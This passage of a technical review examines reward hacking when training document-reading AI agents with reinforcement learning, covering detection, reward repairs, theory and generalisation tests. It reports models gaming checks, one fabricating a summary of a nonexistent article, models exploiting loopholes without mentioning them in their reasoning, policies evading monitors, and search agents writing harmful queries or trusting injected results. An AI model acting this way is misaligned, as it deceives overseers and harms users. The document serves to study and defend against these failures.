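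It is also uncertain whether keyword checks do harm. The hacking rate rose at all four sizes, which is some evidence that they do, but each rise was only about 7 to 11 of the 320 responses. The oracle's instructions list needless refusals, templates, generic answers and excessive caution as hacking, but not invented visual evidence in an otherwise suitable response. The evidence reward was meant to reduce such invented evidence, so the hacking rate could miss much of that reward's benefit.

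The general conclusion is still plausible, because a model can earn keyword credit by naming objects without using them. Rewarding a document agent for mentioning a table or a page number would be unwise unless something checks the table's contents.

Yao and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning creates new failures, and cite settings in which the newly rewarded failure rate exceeds the hacking rate. Their figure includes only settings where this is true, and they don't give the rate for the others in the text. The measure also doesn't account for whether the supervised model's response was already hacked. If the supervised model had already hacked the reward in 12 of the 16 cases in the worked example, training would have created only four new failures, but the rate would still be 40%. The reward-oracle gap is better evidence because it compares both models directly. Under the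 outcome-only reward, it was −0.98 for the smallest model and −0.64 for the largest.

All these results depend on one oracle, without human checks. The oracle is from the same model family as the policy, so the two may share blind spots. Yao and colleagues leave document understanding to later work.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward. Whatever the image shows, the reward gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Long responses receive a further penalty.

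GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes. The rates were 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable.

GRPO may do better partly because it learns more slowly. Suppose one of eight attempts produces the exact sentence and the other seven score −1. The successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and RLOO usually doesn't. The training curves for the smallest model fit this explanation, since RLOO reached a high reward first and GRPO last.

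Slow learning helps when the reward is worthless, but it also delays the intended improvement when the reward is sensible. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward, rather than after equal training, would show whether GRPO reduces hacking or only delays it. The DAPO result also needs caution because the runs may not have discarded tied groups, as DAPO normally does. The only special settings the paper lists for DAPO are its loss function and a clip range of 0.2.

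### Comparing the same question before and after training

Following individual questions is a more direct way to find new failures. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) does this for text models. Its tasks combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers, but the program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed by writing little more than the digits 0 to 4.

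Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with GRPO, using the program as the verifier. On average, the share of responses that satisfied the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is unrelated to the trained models, rated the answers for quality.

They then grouped the questions by whether the response passed the verifier before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on questions where the response failed before training and passed afterwards. This is stronger evidence than the newly rewarded failure rate because it measures how the response to each question changed. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on questions where the response passed both times, so a general decline in quality may account for more than half of the drop on newly passed questions.

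The equivalent for a document agent is to have the oracle mark each held-out response from the starting model and the current one as sound or hacked, then count the questions whose responses changed in each direction. If, out of 100 questions, 12 changed from sound to hacked and 10 from hacked to sound, the hacking rate rises by only two percentage points, although the behaviour changed on 22 questions.

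### How early hacking can begin

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked one exploit while training an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. Xu repeatedly tested whether the model's answers stayed the same after the video frames were shuffled. At first, 75% to 78% of the answers didn't change. Between about steps 16 and 24, the share rose to about 91%, and a second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. A check every 50 steps would have missed the transition.

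Xu also tested a penalty for correct answers that stay the same after shuffling. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when he applied the penalty before the transition, but stayed between 78% and 88% when he applied it for the same number of steps afterwards. This result is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint after finding an exploit, although it comes from one model.

The penalty can also give the model an incentive to answer wrongly. At the weight Xu used in this test, a correct answer that doesn't change earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. In longer runs, accuracy was 82% without the penalty, 61% at this weight and 55% at twice this weight. Xu attributes the drop to the loss of answers the model had reached without watching, but the incentive to answer wrongly could also cause it. Some questions may also have the same answer whatever the order of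 the frames. Keeping the penalty below the reward for a correct answer would remove the incentive to be wrong.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that, for coding tasks, the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine when reward hacking becomes dominant, and that its onset varies even between repeated runs of the same recipe. A full run therefore needs monitoring even if the pilot run showed no hacking. Their simulator learns from small runs to predict which order of training tasks is less risky. The order it selected allowed 96.6% more training before hacking appeared.

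Reward hacking can leave scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies judges biased towards certain wording or towards responses that praise themselves. The biased judge's score kept rising while a score without the bias levelled off or fell. Performance dropped on tests close to the training task, but some of the affected models barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark.

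### A checking procedure for a document agent

Before training, the designer sets aside perhaps 300 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions on documents that don't appear in the training set. The model attempts all of them at regular checkpoints, which are closer together early in training. Software computes the training reward for each attempt, and the oracle scores the same attempts. If the reward rises only on training questions, the model has memorized them. If it also rises on the held-out questions while the oracle score stays flat, the model is probably hacking the reward.

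The oracle needs the page images, the gold answer and the whole trajectory. It should answer separate questions, such as whether the answer is right, whether an opened page supports it and whether the reasoning describes that page correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling different kinds of hacking into a single rate. Plotting the answer, search and crop rewards separately also helps, because a rise in one can hide a fall in another when they are combined.

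People should also mark a sample of a few hundred trajectories to measure the oracle's errors. If it flags a share q of all trajectories, catches a share s of the hacked ones and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, the true rate is

(q − f) / (s − f)

If the oracle flags q = 20% of trajectories, detects s = 80% of those with reward hacking and wrongly flags f = 10% of the rest, the true rate of reward hacking is about 14%. The designer has to repeat this check late in training, because s falls if the policy finds an exploit that the oracle doesn't recognize. The designer should also test the choice of oracle on their own trajectories, because *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that compares six language models as detectors of reward hacking, leaves open whether its results are stable across data sources.

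When the reward rises but the oracle score stays flat, the designer still has to find the exploit. The next check is to remove the gold page or change a number on it, as described in the section on visual evidence, and see whether the answers change. The designer can also score the original and edited versions as a pair, giving credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that ignores the page then scores zero, even if it guesses the original answer.

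Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Reward, Different Skills* why accuracy alone can mislead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry questions in two runs of 400 steps each. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% in one run and 45% in the other, but the model got worse at finding a named point in an image and reading its coordinate. On a separate set of paired images that tested this skill, the share of pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

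Ye and colleagues also show a limit of removing pages at test time. When tested with real images, models trained on blank grey images gained about half as much accuracy as models trained on real ones at 3 billion parameters, and 78% as much at 7 billion. When they removed the test images from the 3-billion-parameter models, nearly all the gain disappeared, even for the models trained on blank images. Removing pages at test time therefore shows whether a model uses them to answer, but not whether training improved its reading. Testing for that improvement requires a short control run with blank pages in training.

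The agent's software can record most other signs of reward hacking with almost no overhead. The table shows the signs that exploits from earlier sections would produce.

| Exploit | What changes in the records | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| naming two candidate answers | answers get longer | the oracle rejects answers that don't choose |
| answering from memory | fewer searches, or none | answers stay the same without the gold page |
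| retrieving one gold page repeatedly | more returned pages, but no more distinct ones | the search reward rises while recall of distinct gold pages stays flat |
| listing every opened page as relevant | the list grows as long as the number of opened pages | a smaller share of listed pages is gold |
| cropping whole pages, or one region many times | crops cover most of the page or overlap heavily | accuracy is the same when the tool returns black crops |
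| answering questions that have no answer | abstention falls | accuracy falls on the unanswerable questions |
| inventing evidence for a correct answer | often nothing | a person compares the reasoning with the page |
| making vague claims that a checker can't refute | fewer numbers and labels in the reasoning | a person finds fewer checkable claims in the same length of text |

A change in these counts doesn't prove that the model is hacking the reward. The model may search more because it has learned not to give up, or write longer answers because it explains them better. The designer can use the counts to choose which trajectories to read.

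Reading the highest-reward trajectories finds exploits faster than reading a random sample. If 2% of trajectories contain an exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none. If 20% of the highest-reward trajectories contain it, a sample of 20 from those has a 1% chance of missing it. With a right-or-wrong reward, too many trajectories tie for the maximum to single out the best ones. The designer can instead read those whose reward rose most since the start of training, or those where the reward and the oracle disagree. The designer still needs a small random sample to estimate how common an exploit is.

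### Repairing the reward without creating a new exploit

Once the oracle has revealed an exploit, it is safer to fix the specific flaw than to add the oracle's score to the reward, which would leave the designer with no independent measure. A monitor can also lose accuracy when training penalizes what it detects, as Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

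A fix for one exploit can create another. Yoon and colleagues noticed that responses which satisfied constraints without answering the request were improbable given the request alone, so they added a bonus for responses that had a high probability under the starting model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then wrote long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it reached without the bonus.

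Their final method, CALIF, gives a bonus only to responses whose average log-probability per token, given the request alone, falls within a range. For each request, the starting model writes one response with the constraints and one without, and the averages for these two responses set the lower and upper limits. A response within the limits gets the bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, and any response above the upper limit gets no reward at all. Across the five configurations, average quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting value, and the share of satisfied constraints rose to 34.6%. This increase was less than half of the increase with the uncorrected reward, though some of that larger increase came from responses that didn't answer the request.

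Increasing the KL penalty was less effective than CALIF because it prevented the exploit largely by preventing learning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, compared with 22.2% before training and 28.8% with CALIF.

CALIF shouldn't be applied directly to document questions. If an answer is probable given the question alone, the model can guess it without the pages, so the bonus would reward answering from memory. Limiting a bonus at both ends also applies to document questions, and the lenient crop reward in the section on visual evidence is one example.

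### Is reward hacking unavoidable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that repairs can never finish the job. They describe the quality of a model's work as several separate dimensions, of which any evaluation measures only some. The model has a limited amount of effort to divide among them, and training changes how much each dimension counts:

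measured: λ · r + (1 − λ) · w

unmeasured: (1 − λ) · w

Here w is how much the designer values the dimension, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reward drives the model's behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions lose weight relative to measured ones, so the model gives them too little effort. The proof assumes only that extra effort always helps, with diminishing returns, and that the model responds to the reward.

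Suppose a designer values right answers and sound evidence equally, but the reward measures only answers. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, answers have a weight of 1 and evidence 0.5. If the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, an even split is best, but the model spends 80% of its effort on answers and 20% on evidence. Total quality is then about 5% below the best possible.

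Wang and Huang compare the model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training, so a model with a small shortfall like this can still have improved a lot during training. Their result doesn't imply that the oracle score will stagnate or fall while the reward rises. They also treat effort on each dimension as separate, although reading a table carefully improves both the answer and the evidence. They accept that such overlap reduces the distortion, but argue that some remains.

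They also claim that adding tools makes hacking worse without limit. Each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds at least one dimension of quality. If every pair interacts, three tools give at least 6 dimensions and six tools give at least 21. Evaluation can't expand as fast, so the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero as tools are added.

The distortion need not keep growing. If the example has 10 equally valued dimensions and still measures only one, total quality is 3.5% below the best possible, and with 100 dimensions it is 0.5% below, because the reward distorts only a small part of what matters. The shortfall could grow if the reward's weight on the measured dimension also grew, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about weights that the paper doesn't state. Document agents also have only three to six actions, far from the limit in the proof. Wang and Huang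 leave experiments to future work.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all stochastic policies, a reward can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable rewards always exist. The theorem shows that some policy can exploit almost any imperfect reward, but not that training will find that policy.

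Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which errors training exploits. An error usually does no harm if the wrongly scored output scores below the policy's average. In the near miss from the section on answer rewards, "2018" scores 0.75 although the right year is 2019. On an easy question where six of eight attempts are right, one says "2018" and one scores 0, the average is 0.84, so training discourages the near miss. The verifier's flaw does harm on hard questions, where most attempts score 0 and training reinforces the near miss.

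Scoring an output too low can even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs if it produces them much more often than excellent ones. They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier and each earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both constraints could then teach the model both.

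This is relevant to rewards for finding the right page without answering correctly. A model that often finds pages but seldom reads them correctly might learn to collect only the partial reward. The risk is smaller than in the experiment, though, because finding the page is usually a step towards the right answer. In the theory, a mediocre output doesn't necessarily block progress when it resembles the best one. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single input and exact gradients, so they can help in choosing what to test but don't predict the result for a document agent.

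Errors on outputs that the starting model rarely produces are also harmless at first. For the errors to stay harmless over a longer run, those outputs must be exponentially rarer in the starting model, so an exploit that never appears in tests before training can still matter later. A reward model's accuracy before training is a poor guide too. Across 13 reward models, Shang and colleagues found correlations below 0.4 between several measures of accuracy and how much training improved the policy. To find out whether a verifier's errors are harmful, a designer has to measure how they affect the policy's behavior during the run.

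## Testing whether the training carries over to new documents and other conduct

Checks during training show how a model behaves on questions similar to its training questions, but users will give it other kinds of documents, connect it to other search engines and sometimes ask it for something harmful. Testing for this means checking separately whether its skill at finding and reading pages carries over and whether its bad habits do. A model that searches unfamiliar reports well may also be good at finding material it should have refused to look for.

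### Doc-V* on unfamiliar benchmarks

The table shows the scores Zheng and colleagues report for Doc-V* by stage, on DUDE, which supplied training questions, and on three out-of-domain benchmarks. The first column gives scores for the untrained model, which received the five top-ranked pages from a single search.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Supervised | After reinforcement learning | Gain from supervised stage | Gain from reinforcement learning |
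|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUDE (in-domain) | 52.2 | 58.1 | 64.5 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| SlideVQA | 62.9 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 10.9 | 3.4 |
| LongDocURL | 37.8 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 36.1 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all three out-of-domain benchmarks, but by only a third to a half as much as on DUDE. The comparison is rough because some of the gain on DUDE may come from answers that better fit its metric. The smallest gain, on MMLongBench-Doc, could be partly chance. If a fifth of its 1,082 questions switched between right and wrong, the gain would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gains on the other two benchmarks make it likely that some of the training carried over.

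The supervised stage shows nearly the opposite pattern, with its largest gains on two unfamiliar benchmarks. But this stage also introduced the page overview and the search loop, and the paper gives no score for the untrained model using them, so some of the 15.2-point gain on LongDocURL may come from these tools. Most of the improvement on LongDocURL came before reinforcement learning, so the paper's headline claim of an out-of-domain improvement of up to 47.9% over basic retrieval is weak evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

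The tests also don't show whether the training transfers to other starting models or to searches across several documents. Zheng and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-VL and always searched within a single document, and they note both limits.

### Changing the search engine

The table of abstention results in the section on answer rewards also shows how much Doc-V* depends on its search engine. Replacing ColQwen with BGE-Large lowered its accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc by 5.8 points, and replacing it with BM25 lowered it by 4.6. Both drops are larger than the 2.3 points that reinforcement learning had added. The agent also opened more pages per question, 8.4 with BGE-Large and 9.2 with BM25, up from 5.6 with ColQwen. The F1 score of the pages it declared relevant fell from 49.7 to 34.0 with BGE-Large and 36.8 with BM25.

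The agent's losses appear to come from worse search rather than from training that fitted it too closely to ColQwen. With BGE-Large, both models lost about 16% of their accuracy on questions with evidence on one page. On questions that need several pages, the agent lost 21% and the untrained model 27%. The untrained model's overall score fell less, by only about 2.5 points with each replacement, because it abstained correctly more often when the search was poor.

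Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent compensates for a weak search engine by fetching pages by number. They may be right, but they don't break down the fetch rates by search engine, reporting only that the agent fetches pages on 14.7% of questions in MMLongBench-Doc and about 4% in the other two out-of-domain benchmarks. A higher rate with BM25 would support their explanation. Testing a second page-image retriever of about the same quality as ColQwen would also help, since a drop in performance would suggest that the agent depends on ColQwen, the retriever used in training.

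### VRAG-RL and UniDoc-RL outside their own tests

Zheng and colleagues also report results for VRAG-RL, which starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 26.6% on MMLongBench-Doc, well below the untrained model's 36.1% with five retrieved pages. On LongDocURL it scored 44.9%, higher than the untrained model's 37.8%.

The first result does not show that reinforcement learning made VRAG-RL worse at reading. VRAG-RL was built to search large collections instead of single documents. The figures also come from the developers of a competing system, who either ran VRAG-RL themselves or collected its scores from elsewhere.

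VRAG-RL's low score could also come from answering questions it should have declined. If it tried to answer all the unanswerable questions, which make up about a fifth of MMLongBench-Doc, its 26.6% overall would mean about 33% on the answerable questions, compared with about 27% for the untrained model with ColQwen. VRAG-RL would then be better than the untrained model at finding answers but worse at recognising when there is none. The paper doesn't report its score on the unanswerable questions, which would settle this.

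MoLoRAG, a simpler method in the same results, comes close to Doc-V*. It uses the same 7-billion-parameter model but retrieves pages before answering, without a search loop. It scored 41.0% on MMLongBench-Doc, 1.1 points below Doc-V*, and 51.9% on LongDocURL, 4.4 points below. Anyone considering reinforcement learning for a new collection should first measure how much they would gain from better retrieval alone.

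UniDoc-RL's average of 71.0% is weak evidence of transfer, because most of its supervised examples came from SlideVQA, which also supplied one of its three test sets and part of another. It scored 38.0% on the third test set, MMLongBench-Doc. Harder questions and failed searches may explain much of that lower score, so it doesn't measure the loss from unfamiliar documents either.

### General models without document-agent training

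The starting models have improved a great deal since these systems appeared. Liang and colleagues tested newer general models on MMLongBench-Doc, both alone and with DocPilot's actions. The table gives overall accuracy and accuracy on unanswerable questions, in percent. Only the 4-billion-parameter model was trained further for DocPilot, and that training was supervised.

| Model | Alone, overall | Alone, unanswerable | With DocPilot, overall | With DocPilot, unanswerable |
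|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.9 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.0 | 36.8 | 72.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.1 | 31.8 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 64.8 | 39.9 | 75.6 | 73.2 |

On its own, Qwen3.5-4B scored 12.8 points higher than Doc-V*, although it is smaller. The two papers may have run the benchmark differently, but both report 42.8% for GPT-4o, so a difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. Gemini-3.1-Pro came within a point of the 65.8% reported for human experts. A gain measured on Qwen2.5-VL may therefore shrink or disappear on a newer model, and a designer should measure it again before paying for the training.

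The larger models answered most of the unanswerable questions on their own, so this failure isn't specific to reinforcement learning on documents. With DocPilot, which checks a candidate answer against the evidence, all three identified at least 73% of these questions as unanswerable. The small model's score also rose by 15.3 points after supervised training with these actions. Abstention can therefore improve along with overall accuracy if the system can detect missing evidence.

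Another weakness of MMLongBench-Doc scores is that the benchmark appeared in 2024, so newer models may have seen its documents or questions in training.

### VisDocAgentBench

*VisDocAgentBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that risk by using 100 scientific papers published in 2026, with 2,375 pages in total. Each of the 120 queries describes one target page. The system returns a ranked list of ten pages, and the main score is the share of queries for which the target comes first. The benchmark scores only the search, and the system does not have to write an answer.

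The queries come in three kinds, with 40 of each. For a direct query, the system can recognise the target page from that page's contents alone. A one-bridge query leaves out a linking concept that the system has to find on another page. One example is a request for a stacked latency chart that summarises the mechanism behind a certain policy. The query doesn't name the mechanism, so the system has to look it up before it can recognise the right chart. A two-bridge query leaves out two linking concepts.

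Hu and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts. The queries omit titles, page numbers, figure numbers and exact captions, and the pages have random identifiers that reveal neither their document nor their order. A human reviewer and an AI reviewer read the source papers and scored each chain of evidence, which needed at least 60 out of 100 from both. For each final query, the researchers also checked the ten pages a strong retriever ranked highest to make sure no other page fitted the description.

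These precautions don't remove every advantage. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also extracted the concepts the queries are based on. Using recent papers helps only if a model's training data ends before they appeared.

The table gives the percentage of queries for which the target came first. Nemotron ColEmbed is a page-image retriever that searches once. The other two are general models that could search repeatedly and inspect pages. The one-bridge scores for Nemotron ColEmbed and Claude Opus 5 can be calculated from their other three scores.

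| System | Direct | One bridge | Two bridges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron ColEmbed | 97.5 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 67.5 |

A single search is enough when the query describes the page itself, and it beat both agents on those queries. It almost never works when the system has to discover two missing links. The ten agent configurations scored from 19.2% to 67.5% overall with the same interface, so having the tools doesn't guarantee success. With 120 queries, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the best few agents is uncertain.

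Hu and colleagues then removed abilities from GPT-5.6-sol one at a time. When it had to choose from a fixed set of 30 pages and couldn't search again, its score fell from 61.7% to 53.3%. When it couldn't look at page images, its score fell to 45.8%. Without cropping, its score rose to 64.2%, but the difference was three queries, too few to show that cropping hurts. Finding the linking pages is only part of the difficulty in two-bridge queries. When they gave the agent all of those pages, the target appeared among its ten pages in 75.0% of cases, up from 52.5%, but came first in only 45.0%, up from 40.0%.

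All the agents tested were general models without special training for documents. Running an agent such as Doc-V* on this benchmark before and after reinforcement learning would show whether its search skill extends to new papers and to chains of evidence. Agents like this produce an answer instead of a ranking, so a fair first measure would be whether they opened the target page.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

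Chu and colleagues (2025) are associated with the claim that supervised training memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward successful trajectories that no teacher demonstrated.

The results on documents don't divide so cleanly. Doc-V* made large out-of-domain gains before reinforcement learning began. DocPilot's 4-billion-parameter model learned only by imitation, yet Liang and colleagues report that it also improved by 7.5 points on a set of financial documents and by 11.0 on DocBench, another long-document benchmark. Neither is among the listed sources of its training questions. Some of these gains come from the added actions, as with Doc-V*, but a model that had only memorised its examples would have struggled to use those actions on new documents.

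*Text Before Vision* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training more directly, on aerial photographs. Like document pages, these are very large images in which the relevant detail takes up a tiny part. The starting model was again Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives the average percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt and the percentage answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts.

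| Training | One attempt | At least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.4 | 85.8 |
| GRPO on general image questions | 36.6 | 83.7 |
| GRPO on the same questions, with a zoom tool | 50.0 | 82.6 |
| supervised training on Earth-science text and aerial images, then GRPO with the zoom tool on general and aerial questions | 60.4 | 96.3 |

Plain GRPO made the model much worse on this unfamiliar material. The second column barely changed, which suggests the model could still reach the right answers, but less reliably, although luck could also play a large part over 32 attempts. With a zoom tool, training on the same questions produced a small improvement.

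The subject matter of the earlier training affected accuracy more than the tool did. The best run began with supervised training that included nearly 149,000 text-only questions and answers about Earth science. When Wang and colleagues replaced this text with mathematics and kept the later stages the same, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 47.0%, about the same as with no training. A document agent trained to search may likewise fail on insurance policies if its training didn't cover how such policies work. This is one experiment on one kind of image, with only 80 steps of reinforcement learning, so the exact figures shouldn't be expected to hold for documents.

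Reinforcement learning can also carry over well when the training questions require the right skill. In the HopChain experiments, Wang and colleagues added questions in which each step depends on what the model found in the image in the previous step. The final answer is always a number, which a program can check. Adding these questions improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for both models tested, compared with reinforcement learning on the original questions alone. The benchmarks included text recognition and document understanding, although the new questions weren't written for any of them.

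The chains themselves seem to have helped. On five representative benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 70.4 after training on the full chains, 66.7 after training on chains cut in half, and 64.3 after training on single-step questions. This is a reason to train document agents on some questions that can't be answered from a single page.

Tests with edited or missing pages are still needed alongside a new benchmark, because the geometry experiments in the previous section showed that accuracy can rise even when training uses blank images.

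### Refusals after training to search

A reward for finding answers favours queries that stay close to the question, even when the question is harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) studied this in text-only Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary factual questions to train the models to search, with a reward that covered the final answer and the format. They then gave the models harmful requests, and a judge model scored the refusal, the whole response and each search query. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 100 requests.

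Under normal conditions, the models refused about as well as before. Qwen's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 after training, and Llama's from 96.2 to 97.1. But with web search, the trained Llama model still wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases, which a test of only the final response would have missed.

The researchers also ran a stress test that prompted the model to search before it could refuse. The original models often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example about legal consequences. The trained models more often searched for what the user had asked and continued with several harmful queries in a row. The effect appeared in both model families and at all four sizes, and was larger with GRPO than with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

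Yang and colleagues report that the safety score of the queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. In the introduction, they describe these as drops relative to the original models, but in the results section they seem to use 69.6% for the difference between normal conditions and the stress test, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Over 200 training steps, answer accuracy rose while the safety of the queries under the stress test fell.

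As a possible remedy, they identified a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to harmful queries, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a query moved the activations in that direction. This restored the original level of safety within 200 steps without lowering accuracy. The penalty is worth testing in longer training, since a policy can learn to evade a monitor that affects its reward. *SafeSearch* (2025), a reinforcement learning framework for text search agents, takes the more general approach of rewarding safety and usefulness together.

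Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on a vision-language model that searches page images. The same result could well occur, because rewards for finding gold pages also favour queries that follow the question closely. A closed document collection limits what a harmful query can return, but it may still contain personal records or other confidential material.

### Gaming the score in other tasks

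A model that learns during training to do what scores well may keep doing so in use. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight text-based settings. They counted a model as gaming the specification if it scored well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend.

One setting closely resembles an unanswerable document question. The model must complete a set of tasks from files, but one file is empty, and a loose check tests only whether every task has an answer in the right format. The honest response is to report that the file is empty. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check's code and then wrote a summary of an article that didn't exist.

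The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the second model was trained from the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the tasks more often in every pair, by a relative 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings, which included the empty file, and 43% in the others.

Part of this increase comes from greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. The two models in each pair also differ in more than one respect, since their developers trained them for their own purposes. The pair with the smallest increase is the closest to a document agent with a cold start, because its first model had already learned from worked examples of reasoning. Even in that pair, the second stage combined reinforcement learning with another method of preference training.

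Allowing the model to give up on an impossible task, or explicitly telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it. This supports giving a document agent the separate abstaining action suggested earlier and testing whether the agent uses it.

A more serious worry is that learning to exploit a reward could lead to misconduct unrelated to the training task. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) examined this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, training four open text models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes in the scoring. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents before this training.

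The models learned to exploit the loopholes in most runs of the first setting, but in the second only the two Olmo models did. Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the second setting, the Olmo runs had average misconduct scores between 5.7% and 12.8% across several tests, and one test, Frame Colleague, produced most of the increase, with rates of 15% to 65%. The synthetic documents alone had already raised misconduct in two of the four models, and misconduct also rose slightly in one of the comparison models trained without loopholes. These results justify testing for wider misconduct after finding an exploit, but they don't show that a document agent that learns to crop whole pages will become dishonest elsewhere.

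Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a stronger KL penalty more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then used the loophole without mentioning it. A reviewer who searches the reasoning for signs of cheating would miss these cases, so checking what the model did is safer.

### Trusting what the search returns

An agent can also cause harm by relying on a bad source. A second work called *SafeSearch* (2025), unrelated to the training framework, tested text search agents with unreliable results. The main failure was that agents accepted whatever the search returned. With GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time when the system followed a fixed search procedure, 77.8% when the model decided when to search, and 57.4% with a more elaborate research procedure. The resulting answers often still looked helpful, so user ratings may not reveal the problem.

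Training on clean benchmarks could make a document agent more trusting, because every gold page is reliable and relying on it earns reward. The SafeSearch results can't test this hypothesis because they don't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They also concern unreliable text, while a scanned page could contain instructions addressed to the agent. A basic check is to add harmless but irrelevant instructions to some test pages and see whether the agent follows them instead of answering the user's question.

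### A minimal test plan

A designer can cover the main risks with five tests. Each should run the starting, supervised and final models with the same actions, search settings and judge. As the Doc-V* results show, we can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of training without running the starting model in the same search loop.

| Test | How to set it up | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
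| unseen document types | leave out a whole type, such as forms or manuals, from both training stages | accuracy, and whether answers change when the evidence changes |
| another search engine | use one of similar quality and one that is weaker | accuracy, distinct gold pages found and pages opened |
| longer documents | add unrelated pages to documents the model can already handle | accuracy on the same questions, and number of searches |
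| unanswerable questions | remove every page that contains the answer, and add questions that never had one | abstention when the answer is missing and when it is present |
| harmful requests | ask with and without a prompt to search first, alongside similar harmless requests | refusals, harmful queries and needless refusals |

Adding pages to a document changes its length while keeping the question the same. Comparing short and long benchmark documents doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer documents often come with harder questions. The designer has to check that the added pages don't contain a second valid answer and, when removing evidence, that summaries and appendices don't repeat it.

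The number of questions matters because the differences are often small. If a fifth of the answers change between two versions of the model, it takes about 900 questions for a difference of three percentage points to be twice its standard error. With 200 questions, the difference would have to be more than six points. Repeating the training with another random seed is also worthwhile if the budget allows, because adding questions doesn't measure how much the result varies between runs.

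To test how the model handles harmful requests, the designer should read its search queries as well as its answers. The designer should also keep the test requests out of training so that the test remains independent. If the final model writes more harmful queries than the supervised one, reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The designer can then return to the supervised checkpoint and repeat the reinforcement learning with a penalty for such queries.
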